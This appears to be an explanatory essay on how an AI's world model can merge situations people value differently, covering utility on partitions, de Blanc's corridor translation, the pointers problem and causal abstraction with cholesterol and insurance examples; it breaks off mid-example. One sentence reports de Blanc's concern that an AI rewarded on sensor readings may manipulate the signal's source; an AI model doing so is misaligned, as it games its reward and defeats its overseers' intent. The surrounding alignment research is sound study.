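# Human value distinctions that an AI's world model merges away

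## How an AI's model can lose a difference that a person cares about

A world model is the set of variables and rules an agent uses to represent its surroundings and predict the effects of its actions. A chess program has a simple one, made up of the positions of the pieces and the legal moves. A household robot needs a far larger one that includes rooms, objects and people. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. On this definition, a model only has to capture what its purpose requires, just as a model of the atmosphere keeps what affects the weather and leaves out the rest.

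A sufficiently general AI system learns a world model even if its designers never gave it an explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to handle a sufficiently varied set of goals, including goals that take several steps, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. One can extract this model from the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

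A model's ontology is the set of states or kinds of thing it can represent. In philosophy the word means the study of what exists, but computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, as *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) points out. A utility function gives each state a number for how good it is, so whoever writes one has to write it in some ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) observes that a programmer who assigns utilities by hand needs an ontology they can understand, and that an ontology an agent has learned from experience may not be understandable to them. An AI may therefore plan with different concepts from the ones people use to state what they want.

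An AI's model may use a single state, called a merged state, for two situations that a person values differently. This causes trouble because the person's utility function gives that state two values, one for each situation.

### A model as a partition

Let W be the set of all possible situations, each described in full detail. The AI's model has a smaller set of states, and an abstraction function f maps each situation in W to the model state that represents it. All the situations that f maps to the same state form a cell. Each situation belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells partition W.

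Let U be a person's utility function on W. One can compute U from the AI's model exactly when U is constant on every cell. First, suppose some rule V gives each model state a number such that V(f(w)) = U(w) for every situation w. Two situations in the same cell have the same f, so they have the same V and therefore the same U. Conversely, if U never varies within a cell, let V of each state be the one value that U takes there.

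Whether a model meets this condition does not depend on the planner's skill or the accuracy of the model's predictions. A model could predict every one of its own states perfectly and still fail, because a prediction about the drawer does not include which paper is in it.

Versions of the condition appear in research on reinforcement learning, where an AI learns to maximize a numerical score given by its reward function. Researchers in this field often merge states on purpose to reduce the computation that planning requires. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires its partitions to have "target-consistency", meaning that no cell may hold both target states and other states. This is the same as requiring a utility function with only two values to be constant within each cell. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces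 via State Abstraction* (2022) assumes that all the states in a cell have the same reward. Researchers can impose such a requirement when they know the reward function as they draw the partition. The designer of a general-purpose world model usually has no complete statement of what its future users value to check the cells against.

### Photographs and blank paper

Suppose a robot tidies someone's study, and its model classifies loose sheets of paper as clean or stained, which makes sense if its designers had scrap paper in mind. The owner classifies them as photographs or blank paper and doesn't mind stains. To the owner, discarding a photograph is worth −100, discarding a blank sheet is worth +1 for the space it frees, and keeping either is worth 0.

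| Sheet | State in the robot's model | Owner's kind | Worth of keeping | Worth of discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained photograph | stained | photograph | 0 | −100 |
| Stained blank sheet | stained | blank | 0 | +1 |
| Clean photograph | clean | photograph | 0 | −100 |
| Clean blank sheet | clean | blank | 0 | +1 |

A refinement of a model keeps all of its distinctions and may add more. The two models here are cross-cutting. Each has a distinction that the other lacks, so neither refines the other. The smallest model that refines both has four states, one for each row of the table.

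Keeping a sheet meets the condition, because it is worth 0 whatever the sheet is. Discarding fails it, because "stained" covers both −100 and +1. In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), the economist Jacob Marschak treats two events as distinct for a decision only if some action has a different payoff in one than in the other. By that rule, the owner's two kinds are exactly the ones the decision needs, and the robot's are useless because a stain changes no payoff.

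What number should the robot attach to discarding a stained sheet? The usual answer is an average. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted sum of the rewards of the states inside it, with weights that form a probability distribution. Those probabilities are the split of the merged state. If a share p of the stained sheets are photographs, discarding one is worth, on average,

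p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 101p.

That is more than 0, the worth of keeping the sheet, only when p is under 1/101, or slightly less than 1 percent. One photograph in every hundred stained sheets is already too many. (Clean sheets follow the same arithmetic with a share of their own, so the stained pile will do for the rest of the example.)

How the states are grouped does not determine p. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that one grouping of states yields a range of coarse models, depending on the chosen weights. The same robot, with the same two states, should discard stained sheets in a study full of spoiled printer paper but keep them in a study where a shoebox of old prints got wet, yet its model represents the two studies identically.

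### What it is worth to tell them apart

If p = 0.05, discarding a stained sheet is worth 1 − 5.05 = −4.05 on average, so the robot does best to keep them all, which earns 0. If it could tell the two kinds apart without error, it would discard the blank sheets, 95 in every hundred, and keep the photographs. Perfect discrimination is therefore worth an average of 0.95 per stained sheet.

If p = 0.005, discarding is worth 1 − 0.505 = 0.495 per sheet, and the robot does best to throw out the whole pile. In a thousand sheets, it gains 995 from the blank ones and loses 500 on five photographs. If it could tell them apart perfectly, it would gain 995 and lose nothing, or 0.995 per sheet, so the ability to tell them apart is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.50 per sheet.

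Both figures come from one formula. A robot that can make the distinction earns 1 − p per stained sheet, and a robot that cannot earns the larger of 0 and 1 − 101p. The difference is the smaller of 1 − p and 100p. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of shortfall value loss, the gap in value between the best possible policy and the best policy that the merged states allow.

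The same number is also the most one should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of what information is worth: the expected gain in utility and the most one should pay. They can differ when a decision-maker cares about risk, but here costs are subtracted directly from utility, so they are equal. A sensor that costs 0.60 per stained sheet is worth buying at p = 0.05 but not at p = 0.005. The same is true of asking the owner a question if the lost time and patience amount to 0.60.

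The AI's uncertainty after a merge is a poor measure of the damage the merge does. Marschak quotes the engineer Ronald Howard's complaint that communication engineers' measure of information treats losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for dinner as the same if they are equally probable. The robot's case illustrates the problem. Uncertainty about a stained sheet is greatest at p = 0.5, where finding out what it is provides one bit of information. But finding out is worth only 0.50, because a robot that keeps everything already avoids the serious loss. At p = 0.05, finding out provides less than a third of a bit but is worth 0.95. The value peaks at about 0.99 when p = 1/101, where the robot has no reason to prefer either action.

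### Three ways to respond

The most direct response is to restore the distinction by adding a sensor and a model that records what it detects. At best, this recovers the full 0.95 or 0.50 per stained sheet, minus the cost of the equipment, though an imperfect sensor recovers less.

Another option is to leave the cells as they are and keep a probability over what they merge, so that the robot decides by the expected value 1 − 101p. This needs no new hardware, and it earns 0 per sheet at p = 0.05 and 0.495 at p = 0.005. But it depends on an accurate p. A robot set to 0.005 in a study where the true value is 0.05 loses an average of 4.05 per stained sheet, while the opposite error forgoes only 0.495. The robot's own actions may also change the true value of p. A designer who trusts no figure for p can use worst-case planning and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which here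 is keeping every sheet.

An AI can also defer, letting a human make the decision or answer the question that determines it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. If the human always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of the expected gain in the cases where the action is good and the expected loss in the cases where it is bad. For a stained sheet these are 1 − p and 100p, the same figures as before, so asking an owner who is never wrong is worth exactly as much as using a sensor that is never wrong.

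Owners make mistakes, though. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, regardless of the sheet, the value of asking at p = 0.05 falls from 0.95 to about 0.36, and an owner who is wrong one time in six is not worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favorable model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. On that model, the owner would rarely let a photograph be thrown away and would err mostly by keeping blank paper. Being asked about every sheet also becomes more of a burden as the pile grows.

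Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace a distribution over possible rewards with its mean without changing its behaviour. Imagine two robots at p = 0.005. One stores only the average payoff for discarding a stained sheet, 0.495, while the other stores the two possible payoffs and their probabilities. Both empty the pile in the same way until the owner walks in. Only the second robot can then work out that asking a question is worth up to 0.50, because the average alone does not show that an answer could change anything.

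The robot's original model cannot be used to estimate p, because it has no variable for the event whose probability is p. Someone has to estimate p another way, perhaps by checking a few hundred stained sheets by hand. Someone also has to notice the merge first, and a robot that distinguishes only clean paper from stained paper gives no sign of it.

### What merging is not

A merged difference resembles a hidden one, but a hidden difference can still be in the model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, divide the variables of a situation into observable ones, which an agent can access immediately when it decides, and latent ones, which are all the others. Their example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet stayed latent until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September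 1846. But the astronomers' model already included Neptune, with an estimated position that the telescope corrected by about one degree.

A robot with a variable for "photograph" and a poor camera is in the same position as the astronomers. A glossy surface or a date on the back raises the probability that a sheet is a photograph, and the expected utility of discarding the sheet is well defined at every stage. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes this kind of updating in its definition of a world model, which has a belief over possible states and a mechanism that revises the belief as observations arrive. A better camera would only help the robot that sorts by stains to sort by stains more accurately. Attaching a fixed split to the merged state does not fully replace a hidden variable, because the robot then has a probability but no way to revise it for the sheet in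 its gripper.

Merging can also look like a disagreement about values. Suppose the robot's model separates photographs from blank paper without error, but its reward function gives +1 for discarding either. An observer could not tell this robot from the original one by watching them, since both put photographs in the bin. Asking each to sort the pile into photographs and blanks would expose the difference, because only the robot with the wrong reward function could do it. That robot needs a different reward function, since a new sensor would not change what it does. Changing the reward function would not help the original robot, because its model has only "stained" to attach the rewards to.

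In the remaining case, the human concept may be coarser than the AI's. A robot might distinguish glossy prints, matte prints and instant prints where the owner says only "photograph". The robot's model then refines the owner's, so utility is constant on each of its cells and the condition holds. Pärnpuu discusses such cases under the heading of granularity. One can describe water as a collection of molecules or, more finely, of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, and a "bridge law" connects a category at one level to a category at the other. Using such a law, the robot can map each of its kinds to the owner's kind and look up the utility there. De Blanc bases a translation of utility functions on this composition of the mapping with the owner's utility function.

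Finding the connection between a person's coarse concept and a finer model may still be hard, and the finer model can turn up cases that the concept never settled, such as whether a photocopy of a photograph is a photograph, or whether a sheet of unexposed photographic paper is blank. The robot can tell these things apart, but its owner has not yet decided what they are worth.

### The pointers problem

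*The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the general problem behind these cases. A person's values depend on variables in that person's model of the world. The question is which variables in an AI's model, or in the world itself, match them, and there may be none. People value things they infer, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, and they care about the actual state of those things more than their own estimate of it. For example, someone can want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out. According to Wentworth, this creates a dilemma for the AI's designer, because an AI that plans with the person's model inherits its errors, while an AI that plans with a better model may have no definition for the variables that matter. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*,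 treats this as one of several related problems with the same name.

If we treat the AI's model as a partition, a human variable has an exact match in it when the variable is constant within each cell. The match can fail because the AI merges states that differ in that variable. It can also fail, as in Wentworth's example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts, because the variable in the person's model corresponds to nothing in the world, in which case no sensor will help.

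Under certain conditions, a human variable is guaranteed to be preserved in an AI's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent's hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's if and only if it meets two conditions. The separate parts of what the agents observe must be independent of each other given the variable's value, and each part alone must be enough to determine that value. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, every region has the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the fine detail of one region gives no information about another. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a newcomer's critique, criticizes this line of work for having big gaps and too few precisely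 worked examples.

Whether a sheet in the study is a photograph is a rough example, because either half of the sheet is normally enough to show it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that any model that predicts how both halves look, and fully accounts for the connection between them, must determine, at least approximately, whether the sheet is a photograph, whatever other concepts it uses. The theorem doesn't apply to the tidying robot because its model predicts stains, not images, so the robot and the owner don't share the observations that the theorem requires.

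## Translating a utility function when a five-cell corridor is modelled as four

When two models do share their observations, we can match their states by comparing their predictions. De Blanc turned this idea into a procedure for an AI that starts with a utility function defined on a model its programmers understand and later adopts a better model. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but the agent's new quantum model may contain no atoms, in which case the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

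One way around the problem is to define utility on the AI's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because any signal the AI receives is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about, and the AI may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state. Each action x has a matrix Tˣ, which holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The new state then produces a sensor reading, and a matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The two models must have the same actions and the same readings.

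Let O₀ be the model on which someone wrote the utility function U, and O₁ the model that needs a translation of it. A map φ gives, for each state s of O₁, a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The translated utility of s is the average of U under that distribution:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r), summed over the states r of O₀.

If φ mapped each state to a single state with probability 1, it would be an ordinary abstraction function. De Blanc also uses a second map, from O₀ back to O₁, and writes it φ⁻¹ even though it need not undo φ, so ψ is a clearer name.

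The maps should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, the maps should match each state to its counterpart, and if the models are nearly identical, the maps should nearly do so. De Blanc therefore looks for maps that let each model stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in O₁ using O₀, one translates the current state with φ, applies the action in O₀, and translates the result back with ψ. The product ψT₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, and in the other direction φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. Both models use the same readings, which need no translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.

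The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a forecast q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the forecast is right. It grows as the forecast gives less probability to what actually happens, and it is infinite if the forecast rules out something that can happen. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The search then minimizes

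Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(The printed formula has an extra map in front of each sensor term, where the dimensions do not fit. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

This sum does not include utility. De Blanc takes the idea of two models simulating each other from computer science, where it is called bisimulation. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how researchers have used bisimulation to group states with a guarantee that the value of policies and the best policy are preserved. That guarantee requires the grouped states to match in reward as well as in transitions. De Blanc's search cannot impose this requirement because its purpose is to find the utility function on O₁.

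### An agent that wants the right end

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and can move left or right. A move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Its sensors report whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five cells.

Intuitively, the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one cell short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. A simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and makes repeated small improvements, found several local optima. In the best result of ten runs, φ maps the new first and second cells to the old first and second, and the new fourth and fifth to the old third and fourth. It splits the new middle cell almost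 equally between the old second and third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which matches the intuitive answer.

The sensor readings almost determine this result. If φ matched the new right end to the old third cell, the old model would predict a reading of "neither end" where the true reading is always "right end", and the divergence would be infinite. The transitions also support this result, since each model has exactly one cell in which moving right changes nothing.

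### A person who wants the middle

De Blanc's published matrices are enough to run the example in the direction that merges states, though de Blanc did not do so. In the calculation that follows, a person has the five-cell model and assigns utility 1 to the middle cell and 0 to the others. The AI has the four-cell model, and the map ψ now carries the person's utilities to the AI's cells.

| AI's cell | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 (middle) | True 4 | True 5 | Translated utility |
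|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 | 0.283 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the AI has to pick one cell to finish in, it picks the third cell in its model. The map matches that cell to the true fourth cell with probability 0.715 and to the true middle cell with probability 0.283.

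Even the AI's preference for the third cell over the second depends on where the hill-climbing happened to stop. The corridor is symmetric, so reflecting both maps gives another pair with exactly the same score, and in that pair the second cell is worth 0.283 and the third 0.270.

If the person had valued the right end instead, the AI's fourth cell would have received the full value of 1. Reducing five cells to four preserves a goal that the sensors can identify. But the middle cell gives the same reading as its neighbors, "neither end", so the sensor terms fit equally well however φ divides it between the AI's two inner cells. Only the transitions distinguish the middle from the cells beside it, and they shift ψ toward those neighbors, because one step left from the AI's second cell reaches the left end, as it does from the second cell in the real corridor but not from the middle.

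The remaining errors are also concentrated around the middle cell. The five-cell model has ten possible moves, counting both actions in every cell, and four of them enter or leave the middle. Under the published maps, these four account for about 87 percent of the divergence in predicting the ten moves. For example, the translated forecast for a step right from the middle gives the right end a probability of 0.496 and the true destination, the fourth cell, only 0.360.

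De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. The end cells always come back as themselves, but the middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbors.

Adding utility to the search would not help much here. A term that favoured choices of ψ that match the AI's third cell to the middle could raise that cell's translated utility toward 1, but the AI would still go to the same place.

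### What the average hides

The AI could also get 0.283 from a person who mildly liked every cell in the corridor. If it keeps only this number, it has no reason to ask which cells the person prefers, just as the robot that stored only an average payoff for stained paper had no reason to ask.

An average can also hide a likely loss. Suppose the person gives each of the cells beside the middle a value of −0.3, perhaps because the floor there is wet. The AI's third cell is then worth 0.283 − 0.715 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Both ends are worth 0, so the AI still goes to the third cell, despite a 71.5 percent chance, on the map's figures, of ending up on the wet floor. Worst-case planning would send it to one of the ends.

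The map's probabilities are also not measured frequencies. ψ has one fixed split for each of the AI's cells, while the real split depends on the route. If the AI starts at the left end and moves right twice, it believes it is in its third cell and is actually in the middle of the corridor. If it starts at the right end and moves left once, it again believes it is in its third cell, but it is actually in the true fourth cell. The figure of 0.283 is wrong for both trips.

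How much utility the AI loses through the merge also depends on the task. De Blanc's corridor has no action for stopping in an inner cell. If utility adds up over every step, the AI's best plan is to move back and forth between the second and third cells of its model. Starting from either end, this takes it through the real middle cell on every other step. No agent could be there more often, even with the five-cell model. The AI loses utility only when the task depends on where it finishes.

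The AI could discover the missing cell without a new sensor. In its four-cell model, three moves right from the left end lead to the right end. In the real corridor, the sensors report neither end after those moves, which contradicts the model. Once the AI has a fifth state, it can find the middle by counting two steps from a wall. But an AI that only moves back and forth between its inner cells never makes this walk, and all its readings agree with its model.

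### Limits and criticisms

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, calling it ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of models, and computationally intractable for large ones. The paper leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. De Blanc also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

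In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) restates the method for Markov decision processes, a standard kind of model in which the agent sees the current state directly. For niplav, the method's main advantage is that it needs no prior knowledge of how the two models correspond. When the models match exactly, the average reward for repeating any one action in the new model also follows from the reward for repeating it in the old one, with a suitably translated starting state. The two corridor models cannot match exactly, because a move right leads to one of four cells in the five-cell model and one of three in the four-cell model, and no blend of three forecasts can give four different outcomes with certainty.

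niplav objects that finite models are restrictive and that de Blanc does not describe the search precisely enough to judge how its running time grows. niplav also objects that a reward on states cannot express a wish to reach a good state sooner, but the usual practice of discounting later rewards would fix this. niplav's complaint that Markov decision processes cannot represent uncertain observations applies more to the restatement than to the original, whose states are hidden.

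niplav instead proposes starting from a known mapping between the old options and the new ones. Someone who prefers land animals to air animals, and air animals to water animals, might learn to classify animals as mammals, insects, birds and fishes. The procedure passes on the strength of each old preference in proportion to how much of each old kind falls under each new one. The resulting preferences can be circular, so a further algorithm turns them into a consistent ranking. This runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the procedure needs the mapping that de Blanc's method sets out to find, and the ranking can depend on whether inconsistencies are removed after each change of model or only at the end. It also could not restore the middle cell, because that cell is not among the AI's four options.

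In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) credits de Blanc with introducing the problem of ontology identification, which is finding what a goal refers to inside a system's world model. Soares considers keeping the labeled examples from which a system learned its goal and reinterpreting them whenever the model improves, but thinks formalizing this requires new ideas. Soares suggests that progress probably requires a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people rarely think about their surroundings atom by atom.

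In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy avoids translation by defining rewards through the observable consequences of an agent's actions, so that the rewards have a meaning in every model. Under this definition, if a state behaves in every possible experiment like a coin toss between two other states, its reward must be halfway between theirs. Kosoy does not know whether de Blanc's translation respects such constraints and sees no reason why it should.

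Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began. In the corridor, the person could define the middle as the cell from which the right end appears after exactly two moves right. The four-cell AI would expect its second cell to pass this test. If the AI had come from the left end, it would really be in the second of the five real cells, so the test would fail and show that the model was wrong. But the test also moves the AI out of the cell it is checking.

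A reward defined this way also cannot depend on a difference that no experiment could detect. Kosoy gives an example in which two states have different rewards but produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so the agent can never learn which action is better.

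## Total cholesterol and cheap insurance plans as merged causes

Merging cells in the corridor left the value of a state unclear. Merging can also leave the effect of an action unclear, because an agent may be able to bring about the same merged state in several ways, each with different results.

Total cholesterol is a commonly cited example of merged causes. In a simplified account, it is the sum of the cholesterol in two kinds of blood particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers do not know that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. Two diets may lower the total equally but change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with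 these diets have different outcomes. Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when setting its value does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

### Two ways to reach a medium level

Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with invented numbers, in which 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. The shares in the table follow from those figures.

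| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Someone with high LDL and high HDL has a risk of 0.3. If a doctor advises them to bring their total cholesterol down to medium, that could mean lowering LDL, which cuts the risk to 0.1, or lowering HDL, which raises it to 0.8.

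Of the people who already have a medium total, 8 in 11 have high LDL, so about 61 percent of the whole group have heart disease. That figure is correct for guessing whether someone with a medium total is ill, but wrong for both treatments.

Spirtes and Scheines consider ways to answer the question of how setting total cholesterol to medium affects heart disease. One can report both figures, 0.1 and 0.8, which is enough for worst-case planning. One can assign a probability to each way of making the change and average the results, as an AI does when it keeps a split. One can also answer "can't tell" and leave the matter to someone who knows more. One should not report 0.1 or 0.8 alone without saying that other answers are possible.

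But a randomized trial produces that kind of answer. Suppose people are randomly assigned to take a drug that brings total cholesterol to a medium level by lowering HDL. Researchers would correctly find a risk of 0.8 for that drug, but they couldn't tell from the trial's data that another drug could produce the same total and a risk of 0.1.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that people usually don't know in advance which variable a drug manipulates. One drug might change only LDL, while another changes total cholesterol and leaves the difference between LDL and HDL as it was. Spirtes also gives an abstract example, which can be pictured as two switches and a model that records only whether they are in the same position. Someone who wants the switches to match can flip either one, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. If the left switch is added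 to the model, "change the match and leave the other variable alone" means flipping the right switch, but if the right switch is added instead, it means flipping the left. Either addition restores everything the merge removed, so a designer restoring a lost distinction may still have to choose what an action on the old variable means.

Sometimes even the direction of causation depends on how one acts. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a system in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. An observer might see only the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ does not. Changing the Y average through Y₂ changes the X average. The paper argues that everyday talk about causes often concerns variables of this kind.

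### What observation can still reveal

Spirtes and Scheines then ask how much one can learn from observational data if manipulations may be ambiguous. In their example, researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and two other illnesses, Disease 1 and Disease 2. High HDL raises the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9, and high LDL raises the probability of Disease 2 from 0.3 to 0.8. The four measured variables give twelve questions about whether manipulating one affects another.

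Researchers who assume that every manipulation is unambiguous can answer six of the twelve causal questions, each with "no effect". If they allow for ambiguity, they can still conclude only that Disease 1 and Disease 2 don't affect each other. Two of the four answers they must give up were false, namely that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1 and none on Disease 2. For example, changing total cholesterol by changing HDL changes the risk of Disease 1. The other two were true, because heart disease causes neither illness.

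The researchers can infer more when the merge is harmless. In a second version of the model, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, regardless of which kind of cholesterol produced a medium total. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect determinate. The researchers can then infer that setting the total to a given level produces the same rate of heart disease already observed at that level, even though they still allow for ambiguous manipulations. They can also conclude that heart disease has no effect on the other three variables.

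The data distinguish the two versions because Disease 1 is correlated with HDL. Among people with a medium total in the first version, those with Disease 1 probably have high HDL, and their risk of heart disease is 0.36. The risk for those without Disease 1 is 0.77. In the second version, both groups have a risk of 0.3. An AI could run the same check on its own merged states. If another measurement still helps to predict an outcome once the merged state is known, the state may cover situations with different effects. The check is not conclusive, because Disease 1 might instead influence heart disease directly. It also requires a measurement that is correlated with the lost difference, and the robot that sees only stains may have none.

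Standard methods for inferring causes assume faithfulness, which means that any independence between variables in the data comes from the causal structure and not from a numerical coincidence. A determinate effect violates this assumption because the two routes to a medium total happen to carry equal risk, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it. They also describe a harder case, in which the two other illnesses are related through a third measured variable and existing algorithms do not give answers that are both reliable and informative. In every such example they examined, the data contained a sign that the algorithm would be unreliable, but they had no general rule for when this happens.

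### Does HDL protect the heart?

The repair in the example includes both separate measurements of HDL and LDL and a belief about what each kind does. Medical research has cast doubt on the belief that HDL prevents heart disease.

Drug developers tried to raise HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. One of these drugs, torcetrapib, increased cardiovascular events and deaths. *Funcionalidade da HDL, Inibidores de CETP e Treinamento Físico*, a Brazilian review, attributes the harm to side effects that included higher blood pressure, so torcetrapib's failure alone is weak evidence about HDL. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib provide better evidence because they raised HDL cholesterol substantially without changing patients' outcomes. Anacetrapib did reduce cardiovascular risk a little, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin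 Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes this to its lowering of other cholesterol. Developers of newer CETP drugs aim mainly to lower LDL.

Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL cholesterol in a different way, did no better in patients who were already taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL. *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* reviews the AIM-HIGH trial, in which HDL cholesterol rose from about 35 to 42 milligrams per decilitre but cardiovascular events did not fall. The HPS2-THRIVE trial, with more than 25,000 participants, also found no significant benefit.

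Mendelian randomization provides a separate test by treating the chance inheritance of gene variants as a natural experiment. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* reports that Voight and colleagues used this method in 2012 and found that variants that specifically raise HDL cholesterol do not reduce coronary heart disease. *Metabolic Memory in Cardiovascular Disease* treats similar results as evidence that the quantity of HDL cholesterol does not cause or prevent arterial disease.

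The evidence from variants of the CETP gene is more mixed. *Genetic determinants of lipid metabolism in cardioprotection* cites a Copenhagen study that linked such variants to higher HDL, lower LDL and less disease. It also cites a study of Japanese-American men in which carriers had more heart disease, particularly at certain HDL levels. Because the Copenhagen variants changed both HDL and LDL, their benefit could come from LDL alone.

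HDL cholesterol may also be a merged variable. According to *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, HDL particles differ in their properties, and CETP inhibitors can increase some types associated with a higher risk of disease. This might explain why drugs that raised total HDL cholesterol did not help.

If HDL is neutral, total cholesterol is still an ambiguous target, because lowering LDL helps and lowering HDL does nothing. Distinguishing the two is therefore still useful, though for a different reason than before. An AI that learned the distinction along with the old belief that raising HDL helps could make a new mistake, which is to raise HDL for no benefit. This is the first half of Wentworth's dilemma, that an AI which plans with a person's model inherits the model's errors.

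### The abstract invariance condition

A merge leaves the effects of an action clear when the merged states all have the same causal effect on the outcome under study. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2015) use this criterion to group detailed states into classes. If the outcome is heart disease, a medium total is such a class in the second cholesterol model but not in the first.

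Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state a stricter requirement, the abstract invariance condition. They work with structural causal models, in which a mechanism computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Let f be the abstraction function and let g stand for the mechanisms. The condition holds if, for any two detailed settings v and v′ with f(v) = f(v′), and for every setting u of the background factors,

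f(g(v, u)) = f(g(v′, u)).

Two values may share a merged state only if replacing one with the other never changes anything downstream that the coarse model can represent. This condition has the same form as the earlier requirement that utility be constant within each cell, but it applies to effects instead of utility.

Because the equation must hold for every setting of the background factors, equal probabilities are not enough. Two insurance plans might each pay nine claims in ten but refuse different claims. Merging them would violate the condition, although a planner whose decisions depend only on the probability of payment would lose nothing. The classes of Chalupka and colleagues require only equal probabilities, which data can verify. Xia and Bareinboim also cite a theorem by Chalupka and colleagues, which says that grouping states by what follows when someone sets them is almost always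 coarser than grouping them by what follows them in observational data. Merging only states that look alike in observation will therefore almost always merge states with the same causal effects.

Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers usually assume the full condition and can rarely check it, because they don't have the true model. Any method that compresses data without regard to causes is likely to violate the condition.

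### Cheap plans at two companies

Xia and Bareinboim propose projected abstractions for cases where the condition fails. These treat a merged value as a probability distribution over the values it covers. In their example, two insurance companies, z1 and z2, each have half of the customers, and both offer three plans. Plans x1 and x2 are cheap and x3 is expensive, and the plan alone determines how likely a claim is to succeed. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive.

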